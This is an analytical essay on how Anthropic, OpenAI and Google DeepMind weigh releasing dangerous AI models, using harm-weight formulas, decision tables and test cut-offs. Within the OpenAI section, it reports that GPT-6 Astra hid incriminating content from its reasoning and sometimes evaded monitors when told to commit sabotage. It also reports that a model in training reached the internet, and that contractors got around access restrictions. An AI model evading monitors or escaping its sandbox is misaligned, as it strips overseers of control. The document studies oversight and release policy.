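| Low end | 0.0005% | $1 billion | 1 | Release everything |
| Middle of each range | 0.04% | $76 billion | 76 | Use the gate |
| High end | 0.2% | $400 billion | 400 | Hold everything |

The range is too wide to settle the decision. The harm weights are also probably too high, because some of the risk would exist without AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's probabilities are too low, even for a world without AI, and particularly doubts that the chance of an accidental release is so small. Mowshowitz also questions how many potential attackers to assume, which matters as much as any of the three steps.

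Mowshowitz's account gives no figures for three inputs to net benefit: what the public would lose if Anthropic held an AI model back, how often the tests miss a dangerous model, and how the harm of releasing a dangerous model compares with that of holding back a safe one. Anthropic's updates page says that Risk Reports "quantify risk," but an outsider would also need these three figures to check whether the benefits are large enough to justify release.

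Anthropic did give a number for automated research. It tested whether its AI models could find the causes of problems its researchers had already solved, leaving out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably diagnose. Claude Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% and an internal AI model called Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic believes a score of about 85% would indicate an AI model able to replace its research staff. Outsiders can compare future results with that figure much more easily than with a rating of "low."

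Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that the model is specialized for internal work or that releasing it would speed up competitors. Withholding the model is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's harm weight. The decision also doesn't protect the public from the dangers of internal use, such as sabotage of the company's own safety research.

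### Harm that would happen anyway

A developer may argue that holding back a dangerous AI model would achieve little because attackers could use a competitor's instead. The marginal risk is the harm added by the developer's own release. Suppose the harm weight is 100 when no comparable model is available. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway, holding the model back prevents only a tenth as much harm, so the harm weight falls to 10 and the threshold probability rises from about 1% to 9%.

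In the illustrative example, an AI model that the test flags has an 8.4% chance of being dangerous. At a harm weight of 100, the developer should hold it. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway, the harm weight would fall to 10 and the developer should release even a flagged model, so the test would no longer affect the decision. If only 80% of the harm would happen anyway, the harm weight would be 20 and the developer should hold the flagged model. A developer that wants to release therefore has a reason to overestimate what its competitors' AI models can do.

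The same argument applies to benefits. If attackers can switch to a competitor's AI model, so can many ordinary users, so the public loses less from a hold. If 90% of the benefits would also be available anyway, the harm weight goes back up to 100. A developer that subtracts the harm its competitors would cause but counts all the benefits of its own release will release too readily.

Marginal reasoning can also lead a group of developers to a result that is worse for everyone. Suppose ten developers have similar AI models, and either all ten models are dangerous or none is. If they are dangerous, the first release does as much harm as 100 wrongful holds, and each later release adds as much harm as 10 more. A developer that expects the other nine to release can prevent only the harm of one later release by holding, so its harm weight is 10 and its threshold is about 9.1%. If all ten hold,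 they prevent harm equal to 190 wrongful holds at the cost of ten holds, so the harm weight is 19 and the threshold is 5%. When the probability of danger is 8.4%, each developer would therefore decide to release, although the public would be better off if all ten held.

This is the main objection to marginal reasoning. Anthropic replies that a single company cannot arrange a joint hold, and that pausing alone might prevent very little harm, or even increase total harm by leaving the field to less careful companies. That is possible, but every developer can tell itself that it is more responsible than the others. The argument is convincing only if the developer can show that its presence does more to make competitors safer than to speed them up. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its work accelerates AI development elsewhere, for example because competitors train their own models on Claude's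 responses.

The policy puts some limits on marginal reasoning. Anthropic must acknowledge when its AI models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and uses marginal reasoning to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its AI models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and state the benefits. The report must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

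If marginal reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives people outside the executive team a chance to reject it. But Anthropic itself judges whether the reasoning played a major role. The policy requires review by outside experts only if the trust requests it, or if a report on models that have crossed the automated-research threshold leaves out important information.

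Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model and can't make that argument. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to it.

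### The dispute over version 3

Critics object that Anthropic weakened commitments that other people had relied on. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that many people based important decisions on them. Before the rewrite, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had already pointed out that the company's first policy, in 2023, promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 in May 2025 without having published that definition.

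Critics also want companies to keep to the limits they set in advance. Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants them to keep the threshold anyway. Anthropic changed how it defines the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, as its models approached the threshold. Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether its own development passes a cost-benefit test.

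Defenders can reply that some of the old limits were mistaken. The first policy required stricter safeguards for AI models that could copy themselves and operate independently, but by October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that the level of ability it had specified did not need them. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin in computing power, because nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. The difficulty of setting limits may also explain the repeated changes to the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic says has been hard to define. A fixed list of tests can also miss new dangers.

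A promise also offers little protection if competition would force the company to break it, so admitting this in advance has some merit. The Risk Reports give outsiders more to judge than the old policy did. Mowshowitz was skeptical of them at first but now thinks that skepticism was mistaken, because Anthropic disclosed many embarrassing failures that it could have kept to itself. Mowshowitz also thinks recent release decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI were good, given what the companies knew.

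Version 3 is closer to net-benefit analysis than the old policy because it allows benefits to count. But it doesn't set a harm weight before the results come in, which would make net benefit hard to manipulate. The August report raised a risk rating without any broad slowdown in development, and the policy doesn't specify a rating at which Anthropic would stop, so the critics have the stronger case on this point. Anthropic could answer them without returning to fixed safety levels by publishing the harm weight it uses, or at least the level of risk that would change its decision.

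### One AI model with two kinds of access

A developer can also make different decisions for different users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, as *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains, but Fable has added classifiers. In the earlier pair, Fable 5 was the public version, and Anthropic did not design Mythos 5 to be safe for general use. Anthropic already treated users differently with Opus 4, when vetted organizations could get exemptions from some of the classifiers.

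Whether to lift the safeguards for a group depends on how many of its members are attackers and how much the others would gain. The numbers in the next table are illustrative.

| | General public | Approved researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual value of full access to a legitimate user | $20 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm from giving an attacker full access | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Harm weight | 50 million | 100,000 |
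| Threshold probability | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose 1 in 10 million people in each group is an attacker. The developer should keep the safeguards for the public but lift them for the researchers, who need full access more, even though vetting has not made attackers any rarer among them. Effective vetting would strengthen the case for lifting the safeguards, but the program could also attract attackers. If more than 1 in 100,000 approved users were attackers, the developer should keep the safeguards for the researchers too. As in Kerr and colleagues' example of two patient groups, a single policy for everyone would be worse than a separate one for each group.

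Safeguards can also reduce the harm from a wrongful hold. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Fable 5 used classifiers to flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development. Fable 5 could refuse a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A biology student whose harmless question went to Opus 4.8 would lose only the difference in quality between the two models' answers. That difference may still be large for difficult research problems, and the people working on them have the most reason to seek full access.

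Separate access works only if the restrictions hold. According to Mowshowitz, a small number of contractors exploited a weakness to get a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. In a larger failure, contractors who rated Anthropic's AI models exchanged 133 million messages with them over eleven months while the biological classifiers were off. The system had labeled the traffic as internal use. About 50,000 people took part, far more than any plausible number of vetted virologists. Anthropic's main concern was that it could have missed similar gaps.

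## OpenAI: releasing GPT-6 Astra after a Critical rating

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first AI model it had placed at the highest danger level in its safety policy. OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release the model, and it limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Most of the examples so far had two options, holding a model or releasing it as it stands. To assess OpenAI's decision, we also need to consider a third option, releasing the model with safeguards, and estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent.

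### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023. Version 2 (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each of three kinds of ability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The AI model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement |
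| Cybersecurity | It removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI research | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | It fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 |

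An AI model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI must protect it with security controls during development and have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model rated Critical creates a kind of threat with no clear precedent. OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing such a model, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

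Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with cut-offs it has chosen in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence, such as tests by outside experts or a laboratory study. The group also reviews a report on the safeguards, which must include an assessment of the remaining risk. It recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

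OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall." High precision means that most of the AI models that a test flags are dangerous, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The framework has no numerical target for either, so whoever sets the cut-offs still implicitly chooses a harm weight.

The staffing for this process is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

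### A policy under revision

Version 2 still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements that described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

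In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI made its first decision about a Critical model under rules it had expected to update.

### Four weeks from warning to release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, was Critical in cybersecurity. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. Like Anthropic in its decision on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI did not give a probability for what it could not rule out.

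OpenAI had already slowed model development after its AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

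The rating relied on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In the expert assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

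Outside evidence was more mixed. In Irregular's simulated start-to-finish attacks, Astra succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it failed every challenge in the top class of Irregular's tests on real software and hardware. So in September, there was stronger evidence that Astra could break into some well-defended systems than that it could break into many.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and restarted the large run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. In the announcement, OpenAI said that safeguards had to prevent misuse by attackers and unauthorized actions by the model, but it set no measurable standard. On a strict reading, the rule required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had specified such a standard. OpenAI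 could reply that the rule requires it to specify a standard but not to publish one, and that it had no duty to halt until it had confirmed the rating.

### Release with safeguards

Let e be the share of the harm that safeguards prevent, and let s be their cost, including extra computing and legitimate requests they block. The unit is still the loss from one wrongful hold. If p is the probability that the AI model is dangerous, the expected losses are:

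- releasing without safeguards: pL
- releasing with safeguards: s + p(1 − e)L
- holding: 1 − p

Safeguards are worth adding to a release if they cost less than the harm they prevent, peL. This gives the lower limit:

**p > s/(eL)**

Holding is better than releasing with safeguards if 1 − p is less than s + p(1 − e)L, which gives the upper limit:

**p > (1 − s)/(1 + (1 − e)L)**

Suppose the harm weight is 100, and the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm but have drawbacks 5% as bad as a wrongful hold. Releasing with safeguards is then the best option if the probability that the model is dangerous is between about 0.06% and 8.6%. Without safeguards, the developer would have to hold any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

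| Probability of danger | Loss: release without safeguards | Loss: release with safeguards | Loss: hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | **0.01** | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.25% | 0.25 | **0.08** | 1.00 |
| 2% | 2.00 | **0.25** | 0.98 |
| 8.4% | 8.40 | **0.89** | 0.92 |
| 20% | 20.00 | 2.05 | **0.80** |

The second and fourth rows give the probabilities for AI models that pass and fail the illustrative test, respectively, at a 2% base rate. Both are inside the range, so developers should release every model with safeguards, and the test no longer affects the decision. For 1,000 AI models, the loss is equivalent to 250 wrongful holds, compared with 396 for the original gate. If developers held the flagged models and released the rest with safeguards, the loss would be 255.

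### Overestimating the safeguards

The upper limit depends mainly on the share of harm that the safeguards don't prevent, 1 − e. If the safeguards prevent 80% of the harm instead of 90%, that share doubles and the limit falls by almost half.

| Share of harm prevented | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05% | 47.5% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 15.8% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 0.06% | 4.5% |
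| 50% | 0.10% | 1.9% |

Suppose the developers believe the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm when they really prevent 80%. They release all 1,000 AI models with safeguards, and the loss is equivalent to 450 wrongful holds instead of the 250 they expected. This is worse than the loss of 396 from the original gate without safeguards. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the loss is 1,050, and the developers would have done better to hold all the models.

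Underestimating the safeguards does much less damage here. If the developers believe the figure is 80% when it is 90%, they hold the flagged AI models unnecessarily, and their loss, measured in wrongful holds, is 5 higher than under the best policy. Overestimating the figure by the same amount makes their loss 175 higher.

Developers who are unsure how well their safeguards work should use their average estimate, as they would with an uncertain base rate, rather than always assume the worst. Developers who think 80% and 90% are equally likely should act as though the figure were 85%. The upper limit is then 5.9%, so they should hold the flagged AI models and release the others with safeguards.

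### When danger is almost certain

OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical and should not be released without strong safeguards, so it considered the model dangerous as the term is used here. The probability of danger was close to 100%, far above every upper limit in the table. The formula appears to imply that OpenAI should have withheld Astra however good its safeguards were.

The formula is misleading in this case because it assigns no loss to a correct hold, even though the public loses the AI model's benefits. That loss makes little difference at a harm weight of 100, but safeguards can reduce the harm until it is smaller than the benefits.

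A harm weight of 100 means that a dangerous AI model does harm worth 101 wrongful holds and brings benefits worth 1. If it is certain to be dangerous, releasing it with safeguards is better than holding it when:

(1 − e)(L + 1) + s < 1

If the safeguards cost 0.05, they have to prevent at least 99.06% of the harm. Rearranging the formula gives the highest harm weight at which release is justified:

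| Share of harm prevented | Highest harm weight that justifies release |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 |
| 99% | 94 |
| 99.9% | 949 |
| 99.99% | 9,499 |

How much the safeguards reduce the AI model's benefits matters less. If they halve the benefits, the highest harm weight falls from 94 to 49 when they prevent 99% of the harm, and from 949 to 499 when they prevent 99.9%.

A developer can also hold the model for a while and release it with better safeguards, as OpenAI did in August. Suppose a dangerous model has a harm weight of 100 and its safeguards prevent 99.5% of the harm. Over a year, releasing it now brings a net gain of 0.45 wrongful holds. If one more month of work would halve the remaining harm, waiting would raise the gain to 0.64, even though the public would lose a month of benefits. A short delay can be worthwhile even when releasing now is already better than holding the model for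 a year.

### How good were Astra's safeguards?

To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers, and used later investigations to find and stop abusive users. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This refusal rate is not the same as the share of harm prevented. An attacker can try again, and ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts may attract attention, and OpenAI uses stricter refusals for accounts it considers higher risk. The other layers could also stop a request that Astra failed to refuse.

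Several layers together can protect very well if they don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose the refusal rate does measure harm prevented and a classifier catches 90% of what gets through. Only 0.85% of the harm remains, just within the limit for a harm weight of 100. But if the requests that get past Astra also tend to get past the classifier, so that it catches only half of them, 4.25% remains and the developer should hold back the model. Pollanen found the same problem with correlated tests.

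OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack other systems on its own initiative. It gave the model extremely difficult or impossible tasks and watched whether it tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The improvement is clearly large, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so outsiders can't tell how rare such behavior is. With no attempts in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with none in 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%.

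To catch the failures that remain, OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, and the monitors can stop a task automatically. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, less likely to include incriminating information in it, and sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to commit sabotage. These results came mostly from tests in which testers told the model to hide, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. The results still make it harder to estimate how much harm the monitors would prevent if the model did misbehave.

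OpenAI added further protection by limiting access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a program called Daybreak Blue. As with Anthropic's two versions of Claude, this makes sense if the approved users gain much more from full access than the general public does. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity. It also said they would cause more inconvenience at launch than it ultimately intended.

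### The UK tests

On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger evidence about Astra's abilities. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

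GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its success rate on this network is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Repeated runs on one network are weaker evidence about other networks. The simulation also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the AI models extra access at the start. AISI still concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Progress was very fast, since an AI model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

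AISI turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks for these tests, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. OpenAI had already accepted that Astra would be dangerous without safeguards, and the tests make this more certain. They provide no evidence about how much harm the safeguards prevent, which is the most important number in deciding whether to release a model rated Critical.

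AISI also published these results almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. To help with the next such decision, an outside evaluator would need to test the model with and without its safeguards before release. The difference between the two results would help estimate e, provided the evaluator tried as hard as a real attacker to get around the safeguards.

### Another pause, and a move toward safety cases

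Less than three weeks after Astra's release, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a monitoring system detected the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated and added barriers.

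In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was a false alarm. This rule is sensible for a high harm weight, because pausing one task does little harm compared with letting an AI model escape. If the rule applied to the September incident, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Developers who estimate the value of a monitor should therefore account for how quickly people act on its alerts as well as how many problems it detects.

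OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes the system and divides a model's life into research, use by staff and external release. According to 日本時事新聞, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. After release it relies more on the model's own behavior, classifiers, and investigations of misuse.

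If the evidence does not meet OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or decide against release. The Safety Advisory Group can review decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee still oversees them.

OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced AI models. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in other industries would be hard. A safety case could include an estimate of e and the evidence for it, but someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

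### Can we infer OpenAI's harm weight?

The Preparedness Framework bases release on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This wording suggests a fixed limit on risk, regardless of how useful the AI model is. Net-benefit analysis would allow more risk from a more useful model. The two rules lead to the same decision only if the fixed limit happens to equal the model's benefits minus the cost of its safeguards.

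Benefits and drawbacks still influence the process. The Safety Advisory Group tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible," and OpenAI can relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor releases a similar AI model with weaker ones. But the framework doesn't explain how to weigh a delay against a reduction in risk.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the AI models it monitored. A December article, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI also described a pause as having a competitive cost. None of these disclosures can substitute for s or for the cost of a wrongful hold, because they describe losses to OpenAI rather than to the public.

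The main public benefit OpenAI describes is better cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief period in which AI could give them an advantage over attackers. If so, a delay now would lose especially large benefits, which lowers the harm weight. But this argument mostly supports giving Astra to defenders, and OpenAI could have done that through Daybreak Blue without a general release. To justify the general release, OpenAI would need to count the benefits to everyone else.

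The decision alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's harm weight. If OpenAI thought its safeguards prevented 90% of the harm and had a downside equal to 0.05 wrongful holds, releasing Astra implies a harm weight below 8.5. If it thought they prevented 99.99%, the upper limit is about 9,500. The decision not to release Astra without safeguards gives no useful lower limit, because safeguards with such a small downside would be worth adding to a dangerous AI model at almost any harm weight.

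OpenAI may already have some of the missing numbers, because the framework requires staff to choose a measure and a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, and to assess the remaining risk in the safeguards report. If OpenAI published these figures with an estimate of how much the public would lose from a delay, outsiders could calculate the highest harm weight that would still justify releasing Astra, and judge whether it was high enough for a model that can break into well-defended networks.

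## Google DeepMind: alert levels set below the critical level

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini AI models, sets alerts for the most dangerous abilities it tests for. An alert should go off before a model becomes capable of severe harm. Alerting early causes more false alarms than waiting for clear evidence would, but it misses fewer dangerous models. The best alert level depends on how many false alarms the company would accept to avoid one miss, which its safety policy doesn't specify.

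### Critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on "critical capability levels." Each describes the minimum abilities an AI model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if it had no safeguards. Version 3.1, from April 17, 2026, appears to be the latest.

| Danger | What puts an AI model at the critical level |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | It helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
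| Cyberattacks | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | It can greatly change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, enough to add severe expected harm |
| Faster AI research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Automated AI research | It can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

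Version 3.1 also added two "tracked capability levels," for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers AI models that understand their own situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated April 2026) that the new levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

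In net-benefit terms, a tracked level is a second definition of danger with a lower harm weight, much as missing a low-grade cancer is less harmful than missing a high-grade one. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Without that boundary, nobody could calculate a harm weight for either level.

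### How the company accepts a risk

If an AI model reaches none of these levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable. The company can release a model that has reached a critical level only if it has a safety case and judges the remaining risk acceptable. When assessing misuse risk, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and whether competitors' public models already offer the same help. Helen King, a vice president at the company, told Axios in July 2026 that it would not launch a model at a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and that none had reached one.

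The framework treats small, private releases as low-risk and doesn't always require a full assessment for them. Google withheld its most powerful AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public on September 30 and gave only limited access to it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This decision doesn't show whether Argon had reached a critical level, since a company may restrict access for other reasons. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed Argon separately against the critical and tracked levels. The company found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

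The GovAI review criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Reviewers may well disagree if they weight harms differently.

### Where should the cut-off go?

Google DeepMind looks for critical abilities with "early warning evaluations," which test for specific threats. An alert can also depend on expert judgment, but the trade-off is easiest to see with a single test score.

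Suppose the scores of safe AI models follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of dangerous models follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. The developer holds every model that scores above a cut-off, c. The base rate, p, is 2%.

Lowering the cut-off slightly catches a few more dangerous AI models but also holds a few more safe ones. At the best cut-off, the gain and the loss from such a change are equal:

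p × L × (height of the dangerous curve at c) = (1 − p) × (height of the safe curve at c)

For these two curves, the height of the dangerous curve divided by the height of the safe one is e<sup>2c − 2</sup>, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Therefore:

e<sup>2c − 2</sup> = (1 − p)/(pL)

Taking logarithms gives the rule:

**c = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/(pL)]**

At a base rate of 2%, this is 1 + ½ ln(49/L). The last two columns of the table show the errors per 1,000 AI models, of which 20 are dangerous.

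| Harm weight | Best cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrongful clearances | Wrongful holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 58% | 96% | 8.4 | 36 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 91% | 74% | 1.7 | 255 |
| 1,000 | −0.51 | 99% | 31% | 0.1 | 680 |

Every tenfold increase in the harm weight lowers the cut-off by 1.15. Each successive reduction prevents fewer wrongful clearances and causes more wrongful holds for each one it prevents. Lowering the cut-off from 1.8 to 0.64 causes about 33 wrongful holds per wrongful clearance prevented, and lowering it again to −0.51 causes about 260.

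A developer that waited until an AI model was more likely than not to be dangerous would use a cut-off of 2.95. It would hold back hardly any safe AI models, but it would miss 83% of the dangerous ones. A harm weight of 100 gives a threshold probability of about 1%, and an AI model that scores 0.64 has about that chance of being dangerous. A developer with that harm weight should therefore act long before the evidence shows that an AI model has probably crossed the critical level.

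### Why an alert can be lower still

When an AI model triggers one of Google DeepMind's alerts, the company studies it more closely and plans a response, which usually includes safeguards, so a false alarm does much less harm than a wrongful hold. Suppose the extra study is a tenth as bad as a wrongful hold and always reveals whether the AI model is dangerous. With a harm weight of 100, missing a dangerous AI model is then about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so the alert should be at −0.51, not 0.64.

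This alert would flag about 700 of the 1,000 AI models. Including the loss from the extra study, the total loss would equal 82 wrongful holds, compared with 430 for a developer that held every AI model scoring above 0.64. Most of the improvement comes from the follow-up study, since closely studying all 1,000 AI models would result in a loss equal to only 100 wrongful holds. The advantage would be smaller if the follow-up missed some dangerous AI models.

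An alert also has to allow for progress between tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a "safety buffer" for this. If an AI model stays below the alert level, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 between tests. To catch a model that will score 0.64 by the next test, the developer has to set today's alert at 0.14. That alert would flag 44% of the models that are safe today instead of 26%, although some of those flags would be useful warnings about a later version.

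### The Gemini cyber alert

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, triggered the alert for cyberattacks, as its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had already done. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tests in more detail.

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 12 hard challenges, each testing a single skill an attacker needs, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The model solved 11, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two cases it found an unintended shortcut, but experts decided it could probably have solved the challenge without one, and the company counted both.

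Google DeepMind then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 harder challenges, which simulate whole attacks with several stages. The model completed none of them, and the company concluded that it was below the critical level. The company kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro. Because of the earlier alert, Google DeepMind tested it further, concluded that it, too, was below the critical level, and kept the safeguards. The model card mentions no change to the alert level. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in an August model card that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most generally capable models at the time, had reached any tracked or critical level.

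The 13 failures are weaker evidence than they look. If the challenges were a random sample of similar attacks, an AI model that could complete 21% of such attacks would still have had a 5% chance of failing all 13. The critical level also concerns how much an AI model helps attackers, and a skilled attacker may need help with only one stage. Google DeepMind expects AI to make attacks cheaper by fully or partly automating individual skills, and the 12 easier challenges tested such skills. However, outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro still struggled with hard tasks, which supports the company's conclusion.

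### When to move an alert

The framework lets Google DeepMind adjust an alert if fast progress makes the safety buffer too small. The company can also update an alert after a false alarm, provided the risks are acceptable and the AI model's abilities are still far from the critical level.

The cut-off rule shows what could justify a change. The base rate or the harm weight might be different from what the developer thought, perhaps because defenders have fixed the weaknesses that attackers relied on. The test might also be better or worse than expected at telling dangerous AI models from safe ones. If the means of the two curves are d apart, the rule becomes:

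**c = d/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(pL)]/d**

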